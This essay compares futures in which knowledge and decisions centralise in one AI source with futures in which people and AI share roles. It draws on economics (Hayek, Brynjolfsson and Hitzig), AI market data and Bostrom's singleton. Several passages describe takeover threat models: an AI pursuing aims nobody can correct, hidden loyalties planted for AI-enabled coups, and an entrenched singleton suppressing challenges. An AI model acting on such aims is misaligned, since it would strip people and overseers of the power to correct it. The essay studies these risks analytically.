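# Cognitive centralisation and cognitive complementarity: two ways to divide knowledge and power between humans and advanced AI

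## The two scenarios and how they differ

Researchers disagree about how people and AI systems will come to divide knowledge and power. Under cognitive centralisation, most knowledge, and the decisions that rest on it, come from a single advanced AI source. Under cognitive complementarity, people and AI systems hold different roles in knowing and deciding, each takes the part it does better, and both parts affect what happens. On a third view, shared roles work for now but will disappear as AI improves.

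Both labels are descriptive rather than established technical terms, and the people who hold these views use their own terms. The closest published wording comes from Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, a paper that treats AI as part of the human self. They contrast "epistemic centralization" (epistemic means to do with knowledge) with "complementary epistemic roles". Their account of centralisation starts with a change in how people look things up. A search engine returned a ranked list, and the reader had to compare the sources and judge which to believe. A conversational AI system searches, evaluates and summarises in one step and returns one answer, so people come to treat it as an oracle. In the arrangement they prefer, people still set goals, make moral judgements and interpret context, while AI recognises patterns at scale, makes probabilistic inferences and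 explores what would happen under different choices. They offer this as a theory and have not tested it directly.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect mixed societies of people and AI systems rather than a "single colossal oracle". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, expect decision-making to become much more centralised if AI can do all human cognitive work. This overlaps with cognitive centralisation but isn't quite the same, because their claim is about firms and economies, and a central office could run on several AI systems.

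### A health service under each scenario

Imagine a regional health service that must choose treatments for its patients and set budgets for its hospitals.

Under cognitive centralisation, one AI system takes in every patient record, scan and supply order in the region. It chooses each patient's treatment, and once a year it proposes a budget for cancer care, mental health, ambulances and everything else. Doctors carry out the treatments it chooses. The board approves the budget because nobody on the staff could work out a better one.

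Under cognitive complementarity, an equally good AI system ranks treatments by likely benefit and estimates the cost of each budget option. But a nurse who has visited a patient at home tells the doctor that the patient will never manage six tablets a day, so the doctor changes the prescription. The board decides how much longer people should wait for hip operations to pay for a new stroke unit. The treatments and budgets would be different without these people's contributions. If they wouldn't be, the human role would be ceremonial, even if people formally had authority.

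### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether AI will "centralise" knowledge often mix up three questions: how much of the knowing is done by AI rather than people, how many independent AI sources there are, and who holds decision rights (the recognised power to settle a question or direct an asset).

*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where information is held from where it is processed. In an election, for example, information about what each voter wants is spread across the whole electorate, but a single commission counts the votes. The commission processes all of this information but has no right to choose the winner.

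Brynjolfsson and Hitzig separate the same questions when they ask what could keep decisions dispersed in an economy with very capable AI. They begin from Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central planner can gather local knowledge, which is what people on the spot know about their particular circumstances and find hard to pass on. Even if AI can gather most of this knowledge, decisions might stay dispersed for any of three reasons, each of which could hold without the other two. People might still be better at some kinds of decision. Separate AI systems might still need to act on their own, even if people have no advantage left. Or a society might prefer human judges and pilots and write that preference into law.

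Setting decision rights aside for the moment, the other two questions give four combinations. Here they are for the health service:

| | One dominant AI source | Many independent AI sources |
|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all the knowing | One system selects every treatment and drafts the whole budget. Staff carry out the plan. | Separate AI systems for diagnosis, purchasing and budgeting settle matters among themselves. Staff do the physical tasks that the systems assign. |
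| People and AI both contribute knowledge | Every hospital uses the same AI system. Doctors and the board add what they know and change its proposals. | Hospitals use unrelated AI systems. Staff compare the answers, add what they know and change the proposals. |

The top left cell is cognitive centralisation, and the bottom right is complementarity with many sources. The other two cause most of the confusion.

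A future of many AI systems with no human role (top right) is still decentralised. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe how it could come about. They argue that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of many limited agents. In their example, no single agent can produce a financial report alone, so one agent assigns the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trend, and the first writes the summary. People can belong to such a network, and in one version they sketch, people mainly direct and verify the work. If the agents instead set the objectives and give people only narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

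An argument against the single oracle is not necessarily an argument for a human role. Evans and colleagues report that some AI models reason better because they simulate a debate among several perspectives. This is a reason to want many perspectives, but not to think that any of them must be human. Evans and colleagues also claim that people will stay involved, but that claim needs separate support.

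When people work with one dominant AI (bottom left), the arrangement is complementary but partly centralised. Evans and colleagues include "one AI serving many humans" among the forms that mixed groups can take. The nurse's knowledge still changes the prescription. But if the system underestimates a drug's side effects, it does so in every hospital in the region at once, and a doctor who asks a colleague across town for a second opinion will get an answer that largely repeats the first.

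The number of AI products can also overstate the number of independent sources. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in a patchwork may be copies of one underlying model, in which case they share the same gaps. Independence depends on error correlation, which is how far two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions. On a set of safety-related judgement tasks, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of two models from rival companies, against 0.41 between people and a model. This suggests that models from two vendors are not fully independent sources.

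The same decision rights can appear almost anywhere in the table. The health board might keep the legal right to set the budget in all four cells, including the one where it approves whatever budget it is sent. Economists distinguish this formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over what happens. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) traces real authority partly to holding the relevant knowledge. That link is why people confuse the questions, but it is loose enough that decision rights can move before knowledge does. For example, the health service could let an AI system decide routine prescriptions to save time, while its doctors still knew more about them.

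### Power held by an AI and power held through it

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A single AI system running the health service may hold this power itself if it pursues aims that no person chose and nobody can correct it. Or it may do exactly as its controllers wish, in which case they hold the power through it.

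80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* treats these as separate problems but notes that some of the same dynamics could produce either. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2022) had already warned about the human version in *How AI Fails Us*, arguing that pursuing centralised, autonomous AI tends to concentrate decisions in an "engineering elite". Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a much more extreme risk, that a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to plan a seizure of power, or plant hidden loyalties in systems that other people rely on.

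A patient could not tell the two cases apart, since the recommendation appears on the same screen either way, but the cases need very different remedies. Making an AI system obey its owners perfectly would remove the danger that the AI takes over, but it would preserve or increase the owners' power. A single dominant source of knowledge also need not concentrate power in a few people. A region could in principle place a single AI system under a board that voters can dismiss, which would centralise knowledge while leaving power more widely spread.

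### Judging beside an AI and judging through it

Two doctors can hold the same post and use the same AI system, yet contribute very different things. Baum and Laux (2026) explain why in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a taxonomy of how people take part in automated decisions.

In complementary intelligence, the person and the AI system reach separate judgements and then combine them. In breast cancer screening, for example, the AI system flags suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to order more tests. In hybrid intelligence, the person forms a judgement through the system. A surgeon operating with an augmented-reality display, for example, sees tissue boundaries and risk zones that the naked eye would miss, and acts on what the display shows.

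The counterfactual test is whether the person could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by independent means. The radiologist could have, but the surgeon could not. Baum and Laux treat this as a matter of degree, and their hardest case lies in between. A clinician in intensive care supervises an AI system that warns of patients in decline. After long use, she has absorbed its way of assessing risk and draws on it even when she overrides an alert. Her job is to catch the system's mistakes, but she now tends to check the same things it checks. Baum and Laux call her position precarious because oversight requires an assessment at least partly independent of the system under review.

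Their term is narrower than cognitive complementarity. The surgeon has a distinct role and changes the outcome, so her work belongs to the complementary future even though her judgement is hybrid. But she is a weaker check on the display than the radiologist is on the scanner software. People who otherwise seem to agree also differ on which arrangement they prefer. Gutoreva and colleagues want person and AI to form a single coupled unit, each constraining the other, which is closer to the hybrid arrangement. Anyone who values people mainly as an independent safeguard should want something closer to the radiologist's role.

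### Gain, augmentation and stability

In an invented example, doctors working alone choose the right treatment in 70 cases out of 100 (H), the AI system alone in 90 (A), and doctors using the AI system in 85 (T). Augmentation is the improvement over people alone, T − H, which here is 15 cases. The complementarity gain is the improvement over either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever does better, T − max(H, A), which here is −5. The AI system helps the doctors, but more patients would get the right treatment if the doctors always followed the AI's choice.

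The distinction matters because a study that never tests the AI alone can show only augmentation. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* set out both measures in 2024 and called the complementarity gain "synergy". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report that across recent experiments the average augmentation is positive and the average complementarity gain is negative.

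Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition formally. A team achieves complementarity on a set of cases if its error is smaller than the smaller of the two separate errors:

L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

They also show that meeting this condition establishes little. A bad doctor and a bad AI system can meet it by being slightly less bad together than alone. Computing the measure requires knowing the right answers, so it can't guide a doctor who is treating a patient. A good average can hide worse results for one group of patients. The condition also ignores how much time and effort the improvement takes. A team that needs an extra hour per patient to avoid one error in a thousand meets it, and so does a team that halves its errors in seconds.

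Complementarity gain also can't be measured for decisions that have no answer key, such as the board's choice between hip operations and a stroke unit. People could hold a real role in such decisions even if their gain on diagnosis were zero. A negative gain therefore counts against shared roles only in work that can be scored.

An arrangement is stable if it persists, or restores itself, after a shock. The relevant shocks are better AI, a serious AI error, and a rival who abandons the arrangement. Next year's system might get 97 cases right, and then the doctors' changes would mostly do harm. A neighbouring region might drop human review and treat more patients for the same money. An update to the AI system is the mildest of these shocks, and Ferrario and colleagues note that researchers know little about whether a complementarity gain survives one.

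A stable scenario isn't necessarily a good one. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when it is so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it, and 80,000 Hours expects concentration through AI to reinforce itself. A centralised future could be the worse of the two scenarios and also the harder to leave.

### Four questions that decide between the views

What happens to the health service depends on the answers to four questions.

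1. Do people still add accuracy when AI is better than they are? Shi and colleagues found panels of people right, and the AI wrong, on 12.7% of their test items, so people have something to add. The difficulty is knowing when to listen to them.
2. Does one AI source learn better than many? A single system can learn from every patient in the region. Several independent systems see less each, but have a better chance of exposing one another's mistakes.
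3. Do people keep learning when AI supplies the answers? Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model an economy in which good personal advice can weaken the effort to learn until shared general knowledge disappears. Doctors who no longer learn medicine cannot complement anything for long.
4. Who in fact decides? The board may keep its vote, its chair and its legal powers, and still have no grounds of its own for rejecting the budget in front of it.

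## The case that AI will concentrate knowledge and decisions

Economists have argued for a century about whether one authority could run an economy. Opponents of central planning relied heavily on the claim that no central office could ever know enough to do it. Much of the case for cognitive centralisation is the reply that an advanced AI system could know enough.

### The socialist calculation debate

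The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) how a state that owned every mine, factory and machine would decide how to use them. Such a state could easily tell that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, but it would struggle to choose between using a river to make electricity and extending a coal mine, because each project uses up labour and equipment that could have made something else. In a market, prices show which project costs less. But if the state owns all the equipment, nobody buys or sells it, so it has no price and the planners can't compare the costs.

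The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in the 1930s that planners could find workable prices by trial and error. A Central Planning Board would announce a price for every input, and the managers of state enterprises would produce as cheaply as they could at those prices. The board would then raise the price of anything in shortage and lower the price of anything in surplus. In the 1960s Lange argued that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second.

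Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought that solving the equations was the easy part of central planning. He accepted that a group of well-chosen experts might hold the best scientific knowledge. But much useful knowledge is local, such as which machine is idle, which ship is about to sail half-empty, or where to find spare stock when a delivery fails. Planners who work from statistics never see this knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot must decide, and that this person can learn the little they need to know about the rest of the world from prices. If a source of tin disappears, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without learning why.

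Central planning therefore faces two obstacles. Local knowledge can't be passed to the centre, and even if it could, no single mind could process it all. Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, writes in a foreword to the same edition of Mises that the Soviet government set 22 million prices and 460,000 wage rates. He also reports a Soviet economist's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a fully checked plan for the following year. Lange's fast computer would have helped with the processing, but it would still have lacked the local knowledge.

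The collapse of Soviet communism discredited central planning for more than a generation (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024). But Hayek's argument against it rested on a comparison that new technology can change. He wrote that the better system is the one that makes fuller use of existing knowledge. That depends on whether it is easier to give dispersed knowledge to one authority or to give dispersed individuals the extra information they need to fit their plans together. AI could make either easier.

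### A headquarters and its local managers

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig turn Hayek's argument into a mathematical model and ask how AI affects it. They start from the property-rights theory of the firm. No contract can cover every situation, so the owner of an asset decides how to use it in the situations the contract leaves out. Ownership in the model therefore stands for decision rights.

Suppose a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. The three parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract could specify, such as a manager's work to learn the neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if negotiations failed, which raises her share and gives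 her more reason to make the effort.

The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs both cafés together. It is at least 1, and at 1.5 an extra hour of effort yields 50% more. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of her effort that a manager can still realise if she runs her café without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

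The first proposition leaves the knowledge problem out and shows why a headquarters would be useful at all. Across the possible orders of joining, a manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives one time in six, and she arrives before headquarters half the time. (In the remaining third she arrives last, and ownership makes no difference.) If headquarters owns both cafés, joining it is worth λ to her, and being on her own is worth nothing because she has no café. If she owns her café, joining headquarters is worth 1 and being on her own is worth α. So she works harder under central ownership when

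λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2

which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always works harder when it owns the cafés. Above this threshold, then, all three parties put in more effort under central ownership, and the total surplus is higher. With α at 0.2 the threshold is 1.6.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be better. Central ownership can still be better below the threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough, so missing the threshold does not mean that a chain should decentralise.

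The second proposition restores Hayek's assumption that local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, and a café produces nothing without its own manager's knowledge. When headquarters deals with one manager, owning the other café no longer helps because headquarters lacks the knowledge to run it, so that deal includes no gain from coordination. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, while the managers work harder as owners. Local ownership therefore gives the higher surplus, however large λ is.

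### What AI changes

AI weakens the first of Hayek's obstacles by making local knowledge transferable. Software can turn paper archives into searchable data, and AI models can learn unspoken skills from transcripts and recordings of people at work and find patterns that no person could have listed. A shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that a retailer with detailed sales data can now know this better than the shopkeeper. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the second proposition no longer applies and the threshold is again 1 + 3α.

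Centralisation still has to meet a threshold. Where cafés have little effect on one another, λ stays close to 1 and the managers may as well keep making the decisions. AI can also give headquarters' knowledge to local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this may make decentralisation workable where it wasn't before, though they expect the centre to win wherever decisions depend heavily on one another. They deal with this other half of Hayek's comparison in a few sentences, but it deserves more. A manager whose AI assistant knows the whole chain's figures might coordinate quite well with the other cafés while still running her own.

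The third proposition deals with processing. There are now N managers, and headquarters can process only K of their cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership gives the higher surplus when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two managers and enough capacity for both cafés, this reduces to 1 + 3α. With ten cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold falls steeply as capacity grows:

| Cafés that headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
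|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Coordination has to make effort about two and a half times as productive at K = 5, but only about a quarter more productive at K = 10. The two rows differ only in how many cafés headquarters can handle. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI is raising K quickly. Models in 2025 could already take in up to about two thousand pages at once and look up facts in far larger stores of records.

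The table probably exaggerates how sudden the change would be. It compares headquarters owning all ten cafés with it owning none. Owning a café that headquarters can't process adds nothing to the deal between headquarters and that café's manager. A real chain with capacity for five would run those five centrally and leave the rest alone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's talk slides describe a more gradual shift, with more knowledge moving to the centre as K rises.

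The model also assumes that the coordination gain is the same for any combination of cafés, which Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call a strong assumption. K measures how many cafés headquarters can handle, not how well it handles them, so the model leaves out the harm done when a central system makes the same mistake in every café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also don't estimate λ, α or K for any real organisation. The model gives good reason to think that AI pushes towards centralisation, but not enough to predict how far or how soon.

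### Evidence from retailing

Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to decide for each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and in 1991 it launched software that generated each store's replenishment orders. Managers at headquarters chose what every store would stock.

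Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest US retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and have over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and only about a quarter by 2017. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of their industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology have grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

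This evidence is a weak test of what advanced AI will do. Nearly all of it predates current AI, and the Mrs. Fields example does so by more than thirty years. Market share is also a poor measure of where decisions happen, since a huge chain can let its managers choose their own stock. Other causes could explain much of the trend. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a finding that most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, and they describe how private equity firms have bought and combined small businesses.

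The two company histories are better evidence, because in both the decisions visibly moved to headquarters. But cookies and packaged groceries are easy to standardise, and two successful examples can't show how often other firms tried the same thing and gave up. The one recent case of an AI model in charge is Project Vend, an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let a model run a small shop. The shop failed to make a profit, though a 2025 model is a poor guide to later ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that past trends may not predict the effects of stronger AI. Testing whether firms that adopt AI then move authority to the centre would settle more, but they leave that to future research.

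### Forces that could keep decisions local

Some knowledge may be hard for AI to capture. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig gave the examples of buttoning a shirt and reading the small movements of a face. Rare cases are a more serious problem because a system that learns from past records has few examples of them, and in medicine, errors in some of these cases do the most harm. Personal tastes can be just as hard to predict when they are unusual enough.

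They answer that people's advantage will shrink as AI systems collect more data and learn from fewer examples. They also point out that the objection conflicts with their premise of an AI that can do all human cognitive work. They are more cautious about the years before such an AI exists. They say the transition could be long and centralisation might not rise steadily, because local decisions have an advantage in turbulent periods, when people must react fast to local information. This is close to Hayek's view that economic problems arise only because circumstances change.

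Delay is a second force favouring local decisions. A rover on Mars can't wait minutes for instructions from Earth, trading software gains from being close to the exchange, and communication links fail. But few decisions in a health service depend on milliseconds, and those that do are better suited to a machine on the spot than to a person. The argument that separate AI systems will need the authority to act when something happens that their agreements didn't foresee also supports giving that authority to machines rather than people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also suspect that centralisation could prevail among AI systems, and cite studies from 2025 in which a single well-equipped AI agent did better than a team of agents.

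Laws, and preferences such as a wish for human judges and pilots, could keep some decisions with people even if AI were better at everything. Competition authorities can also block mergers, and privacy rules can stop a company from pooling its data. In their slides, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this point but assign it to politics and law rather than economics. Laws and preferences are still a large exception, because their propositions only identify which arrangement has the higher surplus, and societies often reject efficient arrangements. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that companies with concentrated economic power gain more influence over policy. If so, the laws that limit centralisation may become harder to keep as it advances.

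### From many headquarters to one source

Even if all of this is right about firms, a society in which every company decides centrally could still have thousands of headquarters, each with its own AI system. Knowledge and decisions would come from a single source only if the gains from coordination were large even between unrelated activities. A regional health service gains from directing its hospitals together, because an ambulance at one hospital isn't available to another, but it would gain very little from directing the region's bakeries as well.

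The model is also hard to apply to a whole economy because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rule out deals between local managers that bypass headquarters. That simplification is reasonable for a café franchise, but across an economy it would rule out ordinary trade between firms, the alternative to central planning that Hayek defended. A hospital and a bakery coordinate well enough through the price of bread, without a common owner. An AI planner might still do better than a market, but the three propositions don't compare the two.

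A single source could also emerge without any central plan. One company could come to dominate the AI market, and thousands of separate headquarters would then consult the same system.

### The market for frontier AI

The main reason to expect one supplier is economies of scale. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is enormously expensive, but a company pays that cost only once and can copy the model for almost nothing. The company with the most customers can spread the training cost most thinly and afford a better model next time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the largest data-centre companies' capital spending is four times what it was when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. Few newcomers could match that spending. But every copy of a model needs chips to run on, and the same newsletter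 describes an estimate that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. While computing capacity is that scarce, a single company would find it hard to serve everyone.

So far, scale has produced several leading developers rather than one. In May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored about 159, 157, 156 and 155 respectively on an Epoch AI index that combines many capability tests. The margins of error were wider than the gaps between the scores, with OpenAI's running from 156 to 167 and Meta's from 151 to 164.

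Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in the first part of 2026, up from the three months it had found in October 2025. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists gaps of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, both from the autumn of 2026. The UK government's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

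Public tests may slightly overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Even a ten-month lead is short for a company that hopes to become the only source. A hospital that distrusted the leading supplier could use its own machines to run an open model about as good as last year's best AI.

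Usage is much more lopsided than capability. The marketing agency Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had over 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, as EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported. A Russian-language report, *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), has Graphite's full breakdown. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) uses figures from the analytics firm Similarweb that count only visits to each chatbot's website, and they look quite different:

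| Assistant | Share of web and app visits, July–September 2026 | Share of website visits, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 81.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini | 5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek | 4% | 3.4% |
| Grok | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Copilot | Not among the six | 1.5% |
| Perplexity | 0.9% | 0.9% |

ChatGPT's share of website visits was 71.8% in October 2025, so it fell 15 points in eleven months. ChatGPT didn't lose visitors over 2026, but Gemini and Claude grew much faster. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported that by another count its share had already dropped below half by June. Both columns also understate Google's reach, because they count only visits to the assistants themselves. Google now shows AI-written answers in 62% of US searches, and people can read these without opening a chatbot.

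These figures support the centralisation case better than the capability scores do on the question of where people get their answers. On the broadest count, four in five visits go to one company's assistant, although rivals' assistants are about as good. But people can evidently switch, and many don't use AI much. Nearly half of US consumers use it and only 25% do so daily, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *a16z report*. An assistant that most people consult now and then isn't yet the source of most of what they know. Consumer visits are also a poor guide to what hospitals and governments use, because these institutions often reach a model through other software.

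Near-parity might not last. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), considers futures in which AI speeds up AI research and compresses years of progress into months. If a year's progress took one month, a company four months behind would be missing what used to be four years of progress. CFG sees open-weight models as a protection against concentrated power. That protection lasts only while companies choose to publish the models and governments allow it. In one CFG scenario, a series of crises over AI-generated fakes pushes the United States towards restricting open-weight models, and a few companies consolidate control.

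### The singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes the extreme case of concentration, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He calls this a singleton. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

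The idea of a singleton concerns who decides at the top and leaves open where the knowledge comes from. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. The republic's citizens could have many different aims, elect its leaders and contribute what they know, so it could be a singleton without cognitive centralisation. Conversely, two hundred independent states could all rely on the same AI system and still threaten one another with war. Only something like the superintelligent machine would clearly be a singleton and also centralise knowledge.

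Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence, because people probably formed many of those larger groups to compete with their neighbours, and a world authority would have no neighbours. He also argues that whoever gained a decisive lead in a technology such as AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. This argument is more persuasive, but it requires either a much longer lead than any AI company has today or progress so fast that a lead of a few months is enough.

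Bostrom also suggests that a singleton, once formed, might last forever. It has no outside rivals, so only a challenge from within could end it, and surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might allow it to stop any such challenge early. Part of this is true by definition, because an agency that couldn't suppress threats wouldn't be a singleton. The main uncertainty is whether anyone could acquire that much power. Bostrom notes that wider use of encryption could make strong central control harder to establish.

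A singleton could be worth having. It could end arms races, for instance, which independent powers may be unable to do even if they would all benefit. But a singleton would be stable because it has no rivals, and that would also make a bad one very hard to correct. When a country adopts ruinous policies today, some of its people can emigrate, other countries can overtake it, and its reformers can point to places that are better run. Bostrom notes that none of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton, although a good one might preserve a variety of societies as a precaution.

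## The case for a lasting division of roles between people and AI

Defenders of shared roles mostly reject the idea of a single AI system that outgrows everyone else. They doubt that intelligence develops that way, and some think merely trying to build such a system concentrates power.

### What its defenders believe

In 2021, Siddarth and colleagues described three commitments they saw at the leading AI companies. The companies measured progress by comparing machines with people, valued systems that work without human input, and gave a few engineers control over a great deal of money. Siddarth and colleagues argue that the third commitment follows from the first two, because a company that wants to prove a machine is intelligent on its own will put as many resources as it can into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model. Microsoft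 invested $1 billion in its development through OpenAI, which had about 150 employees. Siddarth and colleagues estimate that this was roughly as much per employee as the Soviet Union invested in 1975 for each employee of its state planning agency.

The comparison shows that very few people can direct a huge amount of capital. It doesn't show that they run an economy, since the Soviet agency planned production for a whole country and OpenAI was building one product.

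Siddarth and colleagues want funders to support many cooperative systems instead, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's online tools for public debate. They also praise AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which computers already did better than people. Its predictions help medical scientists do work that computers couldn't do.

James Evans, one of the co-authors, takes the argument further in a 2026 paper with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas. They argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of connecting minds. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge in institutions. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribe who kept the accounts didn't understand their effect on the economy. Evans and his colleagues expect the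 next leap to come from billions of people dealing with an even larger number of AI agents.

Gutoreva and colleagues call their coupled unit of person and AI "symbiotic cognition". They accept some loss of skills, because writing and calculators also moved mental work out of people's heads, but they worry that people will hand over judgement without any rules for doing so. They suggest requiring AI systems to justify their answers, indicate how uncertain they are and draw on a range of sources.

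Only Evans and colleagues make a forecast. Siddarth and colleagues recommend what to fund, and Gutoreva and colleagues propose a design. Even if both are right about what is best, a cheaper arrangement could still displace shared roles. To show that these roles will last, their defenders need an argument that still works when AI is very good. There are four main candidates.

### Intelligence is social

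The argument from the social nature of intelligence has three premises:

1. Intelligence has grown mostly through better ways of organising many minds, rather than through better individual minds.
2. AI will become more capable in the same way.
3. People will be among the minds that it organises.

The history supports the first premise fairly well. Siddarth and colleagues add that humans with modern anatomy improved their stone tools very slowly when they had no institutions for sharing and remembering what they learned.

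Evidence for the second comes from the simulated debate that Evans and colleagues report inside reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Strengthening the debate made the models more accurate, and models produced more of it when their training rewarded only correct answers. Siddarth and colleagues add a more theoretical reason, that some problems are too large for any one system. For example, recording a student's preferences over every possible timetable for one semester could take more storage than all the world's computers have. A system that can draw on computing power elsewhere, including human brains, should therefore gain from communicating.

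But a debate inside DeepSeek-R1 takes place within one product. A dominant company could sell a single model that contained hundreds of viewpoints, and everyone would still depend on that company.

The third premise is much weaker, because much of what Evans and colleagues describe would work just as well in a society made up only of AI systems. An AI agent can copy itself, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues compare good institutions to a courtroom, which works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are clear roles, whoever fills them. If it doesn't matter who fills the roles, AI systems could fill all of them. The paper's examples of checks on power are a labour department's AI auditing a company's hiring algorithm and a court's AI reviewing a risk assessment by the government's AI. Evans and colleagues also expect most future minds to be non-biological.

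One reply is that AI learned from human culture and is entering a world full of people. This explains why societies of people and AI would come first, but not why they would last.

Another argument for a lasting division of roles is that AI agents left to themselves might all become alike. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studies agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to its subtitle, humans keep the agents novel amid "semantic collapse". Its survey of the agents' owners is weak evidence for this. Only 53 of the 285 people invited gave usable answers, and all of them owned agents that already differed from other agents, so the survey can't show whether the owners of more typical agents behaved differently. Developers might also find ways to keep agents varied without ongoing human help.

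The best reply is Evans and colleagues' argument that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. If AI systems held every position in the courtroom, people could not correct a fault that those systems shared. This argument about power is a good reason to keep people in the institutions, but it doesn't show that they would make the institutions more intelligent.

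What "more intelligent" means also depends on values, because someone has to choose what counts as success. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) point out in *Unsocial Intelligence* that calling something intelligent both describes an ability and expresses approval of it. OpenAI's definition of AGI, for example, counts only economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people care about.

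### People know their own lives and values

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer must choose between two treatments. One would probably give her four more months but keep her in hospital for most of them. The other would let her go home. The argument for giving her a role in the decision is as follows:

1. The right treatment depends on her circumstances and on what she cares about.
2. She knows these things better than anyone else does.
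3. She can't pass all of this knowledge on in advance.

AI most directly threatens the part about circumstances. A system with access to her records, her messages and the sensors in her home might know better than she does how often she falls or forgets a tablet. Her values are harder to collect, because she may never have asked herself how much four months in hospital would be worth, and may only find out by thinking about it now.

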